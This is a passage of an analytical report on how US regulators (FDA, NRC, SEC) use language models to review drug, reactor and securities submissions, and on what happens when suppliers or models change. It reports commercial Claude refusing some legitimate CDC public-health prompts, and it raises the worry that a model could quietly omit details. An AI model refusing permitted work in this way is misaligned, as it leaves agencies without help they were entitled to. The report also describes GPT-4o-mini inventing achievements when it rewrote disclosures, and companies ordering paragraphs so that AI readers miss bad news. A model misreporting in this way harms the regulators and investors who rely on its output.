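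Reviewers also need to change their habits when the model changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old model misses 10 of 100 serious flaws and that 8 of those 10 are in scanned tables. Reviewers learn this and check scanned tables by hand. If they catch every flaw there and none elsewhere, 2 get through. The new model also misses 10, but only 2 of them are in scanned tables, so reviewers who keep their old habit let 8 through. Four times as many flaws now get past review, even though both models score 90% on the agency's test.

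Real models would probably differ less than this, since Kim and colleagues found that they often make the same mistakes. Some of what reviewers learned about Claude's weaknesses would therefore still apply to Gemini, but it is hard to know which part. The FDA could find out by running both models through REN Bench, its internal test framework. Without published scores, outsiders cannot tell whether Elsa got better or worse. The employee who preferred Claude may have been right, but one person's opinion in the first days of a forced change is weak evidence.

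### One submission, two models

A drug review takes six to ten months, so an application that reached the FDA in late 2025 could well have been under review when Elsa changed models. Claude might have summarised the animal studies in January and Gemini the main clinical trial in April. If the two models differ in which side effects they treat as notable, the reviewer could miss a pattern that either model would have shown by summarising both the animal studies and the trial.

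Chew and Yang, both lawyers, also see a legal risk. They argue that the administrative record, the file on which a court judges an agency's decision, may contain inconsistent AI-generated analyses, which a company could use to challenge the decision under the Administrative Procedure Act. They advise sponsors to log their exchanges with the FDA and to ask the agency for notice if the model changes during a review. They cite no case in which a court has accepted their legal argument, and no review that went wrong because of the switch.

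The argument looks weak where a reviewer noticed the inconsistency and resolved it. Under the test that Judge Lin applied to the Pentagon, a court can overturn a decision if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Conflicting drafts do not meet that test by themselves, and neither does a disagreement between human reviewers. Courts also often leave internal drafts out of the record. A challenger would have a better case if the final assessment repeated a model's summary that the underlying study contradicted, but that error would matter even if the agency had not changed models.

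A change of model can help a review. If Gemini rereads studies that Claude has summarised, the reviewer can check the points where they disagree. Agreement is less informative because both models may have missed the same thing.

### How dependence arises

The 2026 directive is an example of political interruption. A third party that outranked the FDA ordered it to stop using Claude because of a contract in which the FDA had no part. Anthropic had not withdrawn the product, and the FDA had not found fault with it. Better terms with the supplier would not have prevented the interruption.

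Supply was interrupted again on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An agency that had built a review tool on either model could have been without it for 19 days. That is a small part of a ten-month drug review, but nearly a third of the 60 days the FDA has to decide whether to accept an application for review.

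An AI model can be available and still refuse some tasks. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. A likely cause is the safeguards against misuse in commercial models, since a question about how a pathogen spreads can look the same whether it comes from a health official or from someone planning an attack. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and outside partners to fix it. Judge Lin found no evidence that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution. The D.C. Circuit was more concerned about such restrictions, noting that they had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, as Stanciuc reports.

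People who review vaccines, pesticides or reactor security may need to ask similar questions. An outright refusal is a nuisance, but the reviewer can see it and turn to another source. It would be worse if a model answered but quietly left out the details its safeguards covered.

Updates are another source of dependence, though the court record suggests that fears of model drift are exaggerated. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software but must train a new model to replace it. The Pentagon decides when its model is replaced. An agency that uses a model through the supplier's online service may have less control over the timing. The agency's own contractor can also change the search software or the prompts without changing the model. Elsa's developers were changing the tool every month in 2025, so its behaviour could shift without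 any action by Anthropic.

Low introductory prices can make a supplier hard to leave later. In August 2025 OpenAI offered federal agencies ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 for the next year, under an agreement that Chew and Yang cite. Almost any agency can justify a trial at that price, but the staff time spent learning the tool is a larger expense. The FDA, for example, spent a year teaching reviewers to write prompts. That investment gives an agency a reason to accept a higher price when the offer ends. Agencies do benefit from the cheap year, and nothing in the events of 2026 shows a supplier exploiting its position this way. But a budget that lists only the licence fee will understate the cost of leaving the supplier.

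Finally, a supplier may have interests before the agency that uses its product. When Anthropic sued on 9 March, the defendants included HHS, the NRC and the SEC. A conflict could also arise within a review. An SEC examiner who used Gemini to check the annual report of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be relying on Google's product to find fault with Google's owner. The government offered no concrete reason to believe that Anthropic had ever tried to interfere with its customers' work, and a company caught tilting a model in its own favour would have a great deal to lose. Agencies would still find such a tilt difficult to detect if it appeared only in occasional omissions. (Bodies that oversee AI companies face this conflict in a sharper form, since their suppliers may be the very companies they examine.)

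### What reduces the dependence

The best-supported remedy is to keep several models behind one interface. Because Elsa already offered Gemini, the FDA could name a replacement by the first working day after the directive. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of that week. This is strong evidence that a government can leave an AI supplier after it has started using one, and agencies that can change this fast do not have to accept one company's prices or policies.

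The arrangement has two weaknesses. First, a shared interface makes it easy to add a model, but also to remove one from everyone at once. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its shared AI platform, immediately after the directive. Second, a replacement vendor may have ties to the one it replaces. The FDA moved Elsa from Claude to Google's Gemini, and Anthropic's disclosure to the court listed Google and Amazon Web Services as affiliates, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

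If an agency runs the model on servers that it or its contractor controls, the supplier cannot switch the model off, alter it or read the prompts. This would also address the FDA's earlier concern about Anthropic's engineers seeing agency files. However, hosting does not protect an agency from a government order to stop using the model. Anthropic did not control the Pentagon's version of Claude, and the Pentagon still pushed harder than any other agency to get rid of it. Hosting also does not remove refusals that the developer trained into the model. To avoid those, an agency needs a version suited to its work, such as the Claude Gov models that Anthropic made for national security users.

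If an agency uses a fixed version of a model, its test results stay valid until it changes the model. The Pentagon's procedure, as Judge Lin describes it, is a useful example. Before approving a new Claude model, the department and its cloud providers give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the answers with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic takes no part in the evaluation beyond responding to feedback. But models improve quickly, so an agency that keeps a tested version for two years will be using a much weaker tool than the companies whose submissions it reads. It probably makes sense to fix the version for the length of a typical review and then retest.

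Exit terms set out in advance what happens when an agency stops using a supplier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, but an agency should not have to rely on such offers. A contract could require several months in which both models remain available, and could give the agency ownership of its prompts, test questions and logs. The overlap matters most for accuracy, because staff can run the old and new models on the same files and see where they differ. The president's directive allowed for this kind of phase-out, yet HHS closed its main route to Claude on the first working day after it was issued. The FDA, however, kept both Claude and Gemini in Elsa at first and encouraged staff to start exploring Gemini.

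An agency can start sending its questions to another model over a weekend, but it cannot find out in that time which flaws the new model misses. To switch both quickly and safely, it has to test its second-choice model on real review work while the first is still running. This costs money every year to prepare for an emergency that may never happen. The expense is hard to justify for a tool that drafts meeting notes, but it seems modest for one that reviewers use to look for safety problems in a drug trial. The same tests would also show the agency how good its first-choice model is.

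## Nuclear licensing, where AI drafts applications and helps to review them

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused to authorise a Claude model in February 2026, but it has its own AI review tool, built by and for its staff. Companies and the US Department of Energy are testing tools that write licence applications, so the NRC may soon be using AI to check text that AI wrote.

Applicants and regulators both have good reason to want help from AI. The NRC's review of a small reactor designed by NuScale took more than 250,000 staff hours and covered about two million pages, according to *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2025). That many hours would keep more than 90 people working full time for 18 months.

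### The NRC's review companion

The NRC's tool, SimplifAI, is a set of "companions", each for one kind of work. Each companion has standing instructions, a curated collection of documents and ready-made prompts. *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, by Nakanishi, describes two companions. A power uprate is permission to run an existing reactor at a higher output. An uprate review covers about 120 technical areas, and the NRC aims to finish it in under 12 months.

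The first companion helps the project manager with routine work, such as checking that an application contains the required elements. It can also sort the application's technical sections into three bins, using the NRC's guidance on which sections need more scrutiny. If it puts a section in the wrong bin, a specialist might give that section only a brief look. The prompt includes an instruction to explain each choice and name the criterion used, which at least gives the manager something to check.

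The companion for technical reviewers does more of the substantive work. It compares the application with precedents, checks it against questions the NRC asked earlier applicants, and extracts the relevant parts of the plant's licensing basis (the requirements and commitments on which its licence rests). It also works with templates for the technical evaluation, in which the reviewer explains why the change is safe.

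When Nakanishi, an NRC branch chief, presented the tool, staff were still testing its prompts on current applications and deciding which of the old questions were still worth asking. Removing questions saves applicants from answering pointless ones, but the tool cannot check an application against a question that staff have removed. Nakanishi said that AI works best on curated documents and that the NRC "will not shortcut this step".

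### Has AI cut months from reviews?

The NRC's public inventory of AI uses, *How We Are Using AI*, had four entries in January 2026. SimplifAI and Microsoft's Copilot were listed as "deployed", which means only that staff were using them or were authorised to. The other two, the government's shared platform USAi and a trial of ChatGPT and Gemini, were still in development or procurement. The NRC has also piloted its in-house tool on an application for a new uranium enrichment plant. According to *NRC's AI Journey* (Flanders and Sall, 2025), it planned to use AI in acceptance reviews and to pilot AI agents in 2026.

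In June 2026 Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said that AI was shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). The claim is plausible because searching decades of old applications by hand is slow, but neither the inventory nor the agency's AI strategy compares reviews done with and without the tools. Flanders promised performance measures in the strategy, *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, but had not yet set any.

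Other changes could also explain faster reviews. The NRC now drafts its safety evaluations earlier and has cut its estimates of how long reviews will take by at least 15%. Its quarterly report to Congress, *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026), gives an average timeliness figure for licensing actions, but an average cannot separate the effect of AI from that of a tighter schedule. The agency could learn more by comparing similar uprate reviews from the same year, some done with the companion and some without, on how many problems they found and how many months they took.

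Caroline Carusone, who became the NRC's chief AI officer in June, seems to want evidence of this kind. In *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* (Wilkinson, 2026), she says she hopes to hear a year from now that "a technical reviewer found relevant information faster". She adds that this must not come at the expense of the quality or independence of the agency's decisions. The AI strategy the NRC is now rewriting could include measures of speed, quality and independence.

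### Tools that write applications

Microsoft's drafting tool, the Generative AI for Permitting Solution Accelerator, writes a document section by section from a project's own files and earlier permits. In *AI For Permitting*, a presentation to an NRC workshop, Lacich of Microsoft estimated that the tool could cut the cost of compiling new permitting documents by 25% to 75%. Lacich also presented it as a way for applicants to check applications against regulations before filing, and for regulators to do so afterwards. The pilots planned with Idaho National Laboratory included a licence renewal for a university reactor.

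A second tool, Gordian, is made by the company Everstar. The Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that Gordian had converted a preliminary safety analysis, written for the department's own approval process, into part of an NRC licence application for a generic high-temperature gas reactor, which is cooled by gas instead of water. Gordian produced the 208-page draft in one day, while a team would normally need four to six weeks.

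Gordian uses retrieval-augmented generation. It drew on three safety documents written by experts and could search federal regulations and the NRC's document archive, ADAMS. For each step, specialists wrote instructions that told the model to cite its sources, listed what each section must contain and explained how to check its own work. The tool also flagged information missing from the source documents, which is useful because people can overlook such gaps through several rounds of review.

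A DOE spokesperson told ANS that the one expert who checked the result found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft. The DOE did not say how long this check took, or how long it would take to correct the draft's errors, which included confusing safety limits with operating ranges. The test is good evidence that AI can produce a first draft quickly, but much weaker evidence about how long an application takes to finish.

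The DOE's announcement also mentioned a study suggesting that AI could cut both writing time and regulatory review time by as much as 50%. That figure matches a projection in the Idaho laboratory's plan for testing Microsoft's tool. Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues first issued the plan in September 2025, before the test.

Some critics distrust the use of AI in nuclear licensing altogether. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) challenges the promises of faster licensing and warns of conflicts of interest, because AI companies are investing in the nuclear firms they want to power their data centres.

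### What Idaho National Laboratory found

In the laboratory's plan, Sinha Roy and colleagues proposed that Microsoft's tool write a preliminary safety analysis for DOME, a test building in Idaho for small experimental reactors. The DOE had already approved a human-written analysis of DOME, so experts who had not worked on it could compare the two section by section. DOE staff would then do a mock review of a later AI version, using the criteria they apply to real submissions.

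*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, February 2026) reports a smaller test. The tool wrote only one chapter, which described the plant in general terms and gave an overview of the safety case. The team assumed that DOME housed a hypothetical gas reactor. They also used a new template, so they could not compare the chapter directly with the approved analysis. Nuclear safety analysts commented on the draft, but the team did not report a mock review.

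The analysts found serious errors. The draft gave the reactor's output as 600 megawatts of heat, 30 times the maximum DOME can host. One analyst suspected the model was describing gas reactors in general. The draft also included emergency core cooling and boric acid control, which belong to other kinds of reactor. Many numbers were missing, partly because the hypothetical design had no final values and partly because the search software could not read tables or images. The draft repeated itself and contained bits of conversation between the tool's AI agents.

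Anyone would notice a stray conversation, but the other errors are harder to spot because they would be true of a different reactor. Finding them requires a reader who knows this reactor.

Even so, the analysts estimated that starting from the draft would save about 50% of the time needed to write the document by hand. This is encouraging, especially since the people who produced the draft were not nuclear safety specialists. But nobody timed the work, and the saving may be smaller for the rest of the document, because a general description is probably easier to write than an analysis of possible accidents.

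Some of the errors came from using an old model. The laboratory had to use a government version of Microsoft's cloud, which in February 2026 offered only OpenAI's GPT-4 series for writing text. The tool therefore ran on GPT-4o, released in May 2024. To see how much the older model affected quality, the team gave two newer chatbots the same prompt for the section on the plant's major structures and scored the results from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

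| Measure | Microsoft's tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical meaning | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceable citations | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

For example, the source document limits leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second. Both newer models gave that figure, but Microsoft's tool wrote 10,500, which appears in none of the sources. ChatGPT mistakenly left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency.

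The scores cover one section, and the three models ran in different software, so differences between the models may not explain the whole gap in scores. A draft with full marks can still raise questions. Claude's passage described a protection system in which two out of four channels must agree, then listed only three channels, A, B and C. There may be a simple explanation, such as a fourth channel housed elsewhere, but a reviewer should ask for it.

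Microsoft's tool was due to move to GPT-5.1 after GPT-4o was retired from the government cloud on 31 March, so its drafts have probably improved. But if slow security approval keeps government staff a model generation behind, applicants will write with better models than reviewers can use to check the applications.

### Could both sides miss the same gap?

Suppose a new reactor has a hazard that older reactors did not, and a drafting tool that works from old applications leaves it out. The NRC's companion compares the draft with the same applications, and with the questions reviewers asked about them, and finds nothing missing. The reviewer accepts this result and doesn't check further. For this to happen, the two tools would have to share sources and weaknesses, and the reviewer would have to miss the omission too.

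The evidence is strongest on shared sources. Gordian could search the NRC's archive, and Flanders and Sall describe curated data sets "for internal and external use". The NRC meets monthly with the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, to discuss the data that AI tools need, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025). Those data sets are public, which is sensible because it helps small applicants as well as large ones and should make everyone's drafts more accurate. It also means that an omission in the data can affect both the applicants and the NRC.

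It is less clear whether the two sides use similar models. Microsoft's drafting tool used an OpenAI model, and the NRC uses Microsoft's Copilot and has been trying out ChatGPT and Gemini, but its inventory does not name the model behind SimplifAI. Which company made the model may not matter much, given the overlap in errors that Kim and colleagues found. However, nobody has published a similar comparison on licence applications.

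Applicants may also come to use the same AI tools. In August 2026 the company Atomic Canyon launched an AI assistant for US nuclear plants, developed with several industry bodies (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, 2026). If most plants adopted it, their applications could all omit the same information, and the omission would look normal to a reviewer comparing them.

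Precedent search favours whatever resembles past approvals, because the software looks for text similar to the application and the list of old questions contains only questions somebody has already asked. When the Idaho team varied the search settings, a loose threshold for relevance filled the draft with features common to many nuclear plants but not tied to the source documents, while the strictest threshold left out specific details such as wind and snow loads. Those results concern drafting, but a review tool that searches in a similar way would face the same trade-off.

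A precedent can also contain a mistake. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes a licence change that appeared to let some plants test certain valves every six years instead of every two. The valves keep high-pressure reactor water out of pipes that cannot withstand it. The application contained no risk information about the valves, and NRC staff did not question the omission. The inspector general found no immediate safety issue and did not substantiate a claim that the agency had abandoned its risk goals. Nothing suggests that AI was involved. But the NRC has approved or is reviewing similar requests, and an AI tool that compared a new request with this approval could treat the missing information as normal.

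Nobody has documented a flaw that passed through a drafting tool, a review tool and a reviewer in this way. The NRC and the Idaho laboratory could test for it by taking an approved application, deleting the description of a hazard that reviewers originally had to ask about, and checking whether each tool flags the omission. Running both tools on the same altered files would show how often they miss the same hazard. Lacich's co-presenters from the laboratory told the NRC workshop that they planned to measure error rates and have experts imitate regulators' questions.

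A rule finalised in October 2026 makes such a test more urgent. It lets companies reuse analyses and test data from DOE and military demonstration reactors in commercial applications (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test*, 2026). Applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The Idaho draft got this kind of distinction wrong when it confused one small gas reactor with gas reactors in general. The NRC says it will still evaluate the safety of each commercial project independently.

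### Checks that do not depend on precedent

The best reply to the worry about shared tools is that NRC staff can do their own calculations as well as compare documents. They can calculate how hot the fuel would get in an accident, and the answer doesn't depend on how well a language model described the reactor. This is a strong protection against wrong numbers, and drug reviewers have a similar one when they reanalyse trial data. It helps less with omissions, because staff can't calculate the effects of an accident that nobody has thought of.

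Experts' questions can fill that gap. Power uprate reviews involve 17 technical branches, so if one specialist overlooks a hazard, another may still notice it. A specialist can also ask about something no earlier applicant faced. This works best if the specialist thinks about the design before reading the companion's list of old questions, since the list may otherwise set the scope of the review.

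The tools can also make reviews more consistent. An inexperienced reviewer may not know that the NRC asked three earlier applicants about the same pump, but SimplifAI can find this in seconds. The NRC's inventory presents the tool partly as a way to keep departing staff's knowledge. For an ordinary uprate, where dozens of precedents may exist and the plant is well understood, this benefit probably outweighs the risk of a shared blind spot. The balance is less favourable for a new type of reactor. The NRC's strategy lists advanced reactors among its uses of AI but specifies "Nth of a Kind" reviews, meaning repeats of a design, where precedents help most.

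The DOE wants a reviewing agent to compare AI-written applications with NRC guidance before anyone submits them. Applications would arrive with fewer gaps, saving everyone time, but this could weaken the NRC's own check. If the agent and the NRC's companion look for the same things, nearly every application will pass the companion's check, and reviewers will learn very little from a clean result about any remaining problems. They would then need to use the time they saved for questions outside the guidance.

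### Deadlines, departures and the inspector general

That time may be scarce. A May 2025 executive order from President Trump gives the NRC 18 months to reach final decisions on reactor applications, according to Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025). The order also requires the agency to reorganise, reduce staff and cut its independent advisory committee on reactor safety to the legal minimum, although it allows for growth in areas such as new reactor licensing.

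The order also enforces the deadlines by requiring the NRC to cap the hourly fees it charges applicants for reviewing their submissions. The NRC has to recover most of its budget through these fees and annual fees from licence holders. Once a review reaches the cap, further hours of questioning bring in no more money. The NRC Office of the Inspector General noted that the caps could make it harder for the agency to recover its costs. The caps also give applicants some protection against prolonged reviews, which were a real complaint.

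Meanwhile, the NRC has lost many of the people who would check the tools' work. Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reported that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that 510 employees, including many experts, had left in 16 months and that the agency had hired 59. The NRC expects a big increase in applications for advanced reactors, and in September GAO's *Nuclear Power* called on it to improve how it assesses its workforce needs.

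These pressures make AI more useful and its mistakes more dangerous. A reviewer with a fixed deadline and fewer colleagues has a strong reason to accept a clean comparison. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) proposes speeding up the regulator's questions to applicants by adding a "lightweight exchange" alongside the formal request for information. Dave, of Argonne National Laboratory, projects a 65% cut in review time and up to 77% in labour. Quicker answers would help reviewers, as long as the lightweight exchange didn't discourage them from asking the difficult questions that take longest to answer.

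In December 2025 the NRC Office of the Inspector General listed planning for AI and assessing its impact, together with information security, among the agency's five most serious management challenges. The office said that AI could improve decisions but that wider use would bring new vulnerabilities, and it told the NRC to develop a framework for adopting AI. It cautioned that the list did not necessarily indicate existing problems. Its concerns were mainly security, skills and readiness, and it did not assess how accurate SimplifAI is. At the end of March 2026 it had seven audits of the NRC in progress, none of them about the agency's use of AI in licensing.

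## Securities filings and companies that write for machine readers

The NRC can have its specialists spend months on a single application. The SEC receives more than 4,500 filings a day, according to slides by Gerig of the SEC, so it uses machine learning partly to decide which ones its staff should read. Investors also use software to analyze these filings, and companies know it. Securities filings therefore offer some of the best evidence that people adapt official documents to machine readers.

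### How the SEC chooses what to read

After the 2008 financial crisis, the SEC began using machine learning to identify possible misconduct faster, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Integrates AI and Machine Learning for Risk Assessment*. A typical risk model is a classifier that ranks filings by features that preceded trouble in the past, such as profits that rise while cash does not.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have a serious problem in their accounts, and staff have time to read 100 filings closely (these figures are invented). If staff choose filings at random, they can expect to find 10 of the companies with problems. If they instead read the 100 highest-ranked filings, and half of those have a problem, they find 50.

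The other 50 problems are in filings that the model ranked too low. The SEC may still find them, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires it to review every listed company at least once every three years. But the model has learned only from misconduct that somebody caught, so it may keep giving low ranks to kinds of misconduct that nobody has caught yet.

Risk models of this sort work best on numbers. For example, the SEC's system for spotting unusual patterns among traders uses large, structured sets of trading data, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight*. Language models are used for text, and the SEC has moved further toward using them since August 2025, when it created an AI task force under its chief AI officer, Valerie Szczepanik (SEC, 2025). Chairman Paul Atkins has since said the task force is deploying tools to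 assess risk before examinations, detect fraud, speed up the review of disclosures and process public comments on proposed rules, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Chair Touts Open-Minded Approach to AI*.

That list describes where the SEC uses AI, not how well it works there. The agency also publishes an inventory of its AI uses. One entry that Gerig cites is a tool that summarises public comment letters. (The SEC's choice of models narrowed in early 2026, when it removed Claude.)

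### An Australian test of AI summaries

Australia's securities regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), tested a language model on a similar task in early 2024. Over five weeks, Amazon Web Services used the model to summarize five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. These submissions are more like the SEC's comment letters than a company's accounts. The summaries had to include mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, with page numbers.

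Ten ASIC staff members did the same task, according to a Crikey news story reproduced in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. Five ASIC employees then scored all the summaries without knowing that a machine had written some of them. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) reported that the human summaries scored 61 out of 75 (81%) and the model's scored 35 (47%). The human summaries did better on every criterion and every submission.

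The assessors described several kinds of error in comments quoted in interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good at*. One AI summary opened with a recommendation about government procurement that was only a minor part of the submission. Another left out much of what the submission said about ASIC, and another included analysis that was not in the document. The assessors generally agreed that the summaries could create more work, since somebody would have to check them against the originals.

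ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told senators that the AI's output was "bland" but not misleading, but according to Amazon's draft report, some of the summaries contained misleading information. A false statement in bland prose is easy to overlook, which is a reason to score summaries against the source instead of relying on a general impression.

The 47% is a poor guide to what a current model would score. The trial used Llama2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023, and the team spent only a week tuning the model and its prompts. ASIC expected later models to do better, and newer models did in the Idaho laboratory's comparison of reactor descriptions. Researchers are still studying omissions, however. *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text* (LeCompte, 2026) describes work by William Grieser, Anthony Cookson and colleagues on what four models leave out and add when they summarise companies' risk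 disclosures and earnings calls. Those models are newer than Llama 2, but smaller or older than the best now available.

ASIC discontinued the experiment after seeing the results, according to IDM's *ASIC calls a halt to GenAI test*. The design is still useful, and an agency could repeat it in a few weeks with its current tool and more than five documents, again using assessors who don't know which summaries a machine wrote. The agency could also publish the results without being asked. ASIC's report became public after Senator David Shoebridge requested it.

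Companies that file with the SEC expect a machine to read their filings, unlike the organisations that wrote to the Australian inquiry, which probably did not.

### How filings changed as machines began to read them

As chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, Luke Ellis took coaching to avoid words that trading algorithms might pick up. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020; published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2023) tested whether companies in general do something similar.

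Cao and colleagues first had to measure how many of a company's readers were machines. From 2003 to mid-2017 the SEC logged each download from EDGAR, its public archive of filings, and released the log. They counted a visitor as a machine if it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies in a day, or if it appeared in the log as a web crawler. Nobody reads that many companies' reports in a day, though a download does not prove that software analysed the file. Machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, and from 39% of all downloads to 78%. They used a company's machine downloads over the previous four quarters to estimate how many machine readers it could expect for its next filing.

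The machines belonged mainly to investors. Five of the ten biggest downloaders were quantitative hedge funds, including Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. Most of the other big downloaders were brokers and investment banks.

Cao and colleagues scored about 325,000 filings on how easily software could parse them. The score covered whether a program could separate tables from text, extract the numbers, and recognise a table's headings and cells. It also covered whether the filing used standard characters and was complete without outside exhibits. Companies that expected more machine readers filed documents that were easier to parse. Downloads by people made no difference to this score.

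Investors' software often judges the tone of a filing by counting negative words. For years the usual list was a general one from Harvard, but almost three-quarters of its negative words, such as "liability", are not negative in finance. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list made for financial documents, which became the leading one for this kind of software. One study found that after 2011, companies with many machine readers cut their use of words on the new list more than other companies did. They did not cut words on the Harvard list, and may even have used slightly more of them, which suggests that some writers replaced one negative word with another.

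The effects in the table are for an increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads, which means nearly six times as many.

| What changed | Size of the change |
|---|---|
| Ease of parsing | Up 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations |
| Negative words on the 2011 list, after 2011 | Down 0.15 standard deviations, or about one word in every 1,000 |
| Words about litigation, after 2011 | Down 0.19 standard deviations |
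| Positive tone of voice on earnings calls | Up 0.28 standard deviations |

These shifts are modest. The average filing had about 16 words from the negative list per 1,000, so a company with six times as many machine readers would use about 15. A change of 0.24 standard deviations would move a typical filing from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

The particular words matter more to a regulator than the average does. A securities examiner would want to notice "restatement", "misstatement", "inquiry", "alleged" and "omitted", which were among the ten words whose use fell most in percentage terms after 2011, with drops of 10% to 35% across all companies.

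### Did machine readers cause the change?

Cao and colleagues could not run an experiment, so their case depends largely on timing. Until 2011, companies with many machine readers and those with few followed parallel trends in their use of words on the finance list relative to the Harvard list, but the trends then diverged. Finance papers take an unpredictable time to reach print, so the publication date is unlikely to have coincided by chance with another change in how companies with many machine readers wrote. The result also held after they accounted for restructurings, restatements and forced departures of chief executives, which might have become rarer as the financial crisis receded.

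In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that takes account of how the words in a sentence relate to one another. Companies whose shareholders had more AI expertise then reduced the share of sentences in their filings that a version of BERT classed as negative. This supports the same explanation, although the data cover only one year after the release.

The evidence that machine readers caused companies to avoid the listed words is good but not conclusive. Loughran and McDonald's paper had been online since 2009, so 2011 is not a clean starting point. Companies with many machine readers also tend to be large, and large companies may have advisers who hear about new research sooner, regardless of who reads their filings. But the companies' incentives fit this explanation well. Those about to raise a lot of money avoided the listed words more than others, and those in industries with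 a high risk of lawsuits cut them less.

### From investors' machines to the regulator's

The study does not show that companies write for the SEC's software. An investor's program can move the share price within seconds of a filing, while the SEC's software can at most prompt someone to look more closely. Companies could look up the 2011 word list, but they have no such guide to the SEC's risk models. The SEC can also demand explanations and bring cases, and the findings on lawsuits suggest that legal risk discourages companies from polishing their language.

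The evidence is still relevant to regulators because companies adapted to machine readers they had no contact with, and a published word list was probably enough to help them do it. The SEC receives the same filings as the hedge funds. If a company avoids "misstatement" to please investors' software, an SEC tool that looks for such words will have less to find, even though the company wasn't trying to mislead the regulator.

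### Clearer formatting, kinder wording and concealment

Companies now need to adapt their filings to language models, which do more than count words from a list. It is useful to distinguish adaptations that help every reader from those that mislead.

Clearer formatting is mostly welcome. Between 2009 and 2011, the SEC phased in a rule requiring companies to tag the figures in their financial statements so that software can read them. DFIN (2026), which sells filing services, advises companies to tag accurately and to keep the narrative consistent with the tables. This helps reviewers whether or not they use a search tool. Poor formatting may be the greater worry. Cao and colleagues found that filings in convoluted language also tended to be hard for software to parse. Making a filing hard to parse could be another way to play down bad news.

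Favourable wording is harder to judge, because companies may use it as long as they tell the truth. Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) tested how far wording alone can change a language model's scores in *Judging It, Washing It*. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, score what 1,416 European companies had reported about their emissions targets to CDP, an organisation that collects climate disclosures. The model distinguished the companies on CDP's list of leaders from the rest fairly well, both when it rated each answer from 1 to 5 and when it compared answers in pairs.

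The researchers then had the same model rewrite the answers of 100 companies that were not on the list, to make them look greener. Without restrictions, it invented material and turned plans into completed actions. When they told it not to, it made the answers clearer and longer and added aspirations that nobody could verify. The scoring was reasonably robust to these truthful rewrites, especially when the model compared answers in pairs. But a tool that sees only the text cannot tell whether a company did what it reports, so an agency still needs inspections and outside data to catch invented achievements.

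AI already writes some of what companies publish. Up to 4.5% of new text in several types of disclosure in 2024 came from generative AI, and nearly 60% of investor-relations staff in a 2025 survey used AI in their work, according to CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention*. *More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, found that AI-generated language was more positive but did not appear to help managers mislead investors. It also found that managers with stronger reasons to mislead relied on AI less.

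Some companies now draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or downplay unwelcome information, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026). The article does not name any of them, so it's hard to know how common the practice is.

In a class exercise at the University of Chicago, Bradford Levy lets students move the paragraphs of a company's annual report but not rewrite them. Some models give less weight to the middle of a long document, so students can get a more favourable answer by changing only the order. This requires no hidden instruction and leaves every fact in the filing, so a regulator would find it difficult to call the result a false statement.

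Companies can also leave things out. Bertomeu, in *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, predicts that managers will withhold more information when investors rely on AI, partly because a model may fill the gap with a hallucination, making the omission harder to notice. The prediction is about voluntary disclosures, whereas the SEC can require companies to cover a topic and ask about it if they don't.

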